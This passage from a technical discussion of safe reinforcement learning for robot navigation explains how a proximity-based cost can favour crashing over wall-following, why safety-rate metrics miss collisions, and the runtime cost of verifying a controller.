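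The definition of the cost helps explain this. Each step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle adds a cost of 1, and the episode ends in a collision at 0.4 metres. A robot that drives straight into an obstacle accumulates cost only during the few steps it takes to cross the last 10 centimetres, while one that follows a wall at 0.45 metres for 20 steps accumulates a cost of 20 without colliding. A Lagrangian method trained on this cost can therefore produce a policy that crashes instead of following the wall. Adding a large cost for the collision itself would reduce the problem, though the average would still not show how the collisions are distributed.

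The safety rate doesn't track collisions well either. Unconstrained TD3 has the second-highest safety rate, although 15% of its runs ended in a collision. When He and colleagues moved VIA to a physical robot, the collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0%, while the safety rate stayed at about 99%. Each check covers only the next control interval, and most states on the way to a collision are still far from the obstacle, so they pass.

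The check took 2.5 seconds per state on average, or nearly four minutes per trajectory. He and colleagues kept the hidden layers at 26 units to make the check possible. They suggest penalizing the width of the action enclosure during training in future work. Set-based reinforcement learning already includes such a penalty, and its controllers were much easier to verify over whole trajectories.
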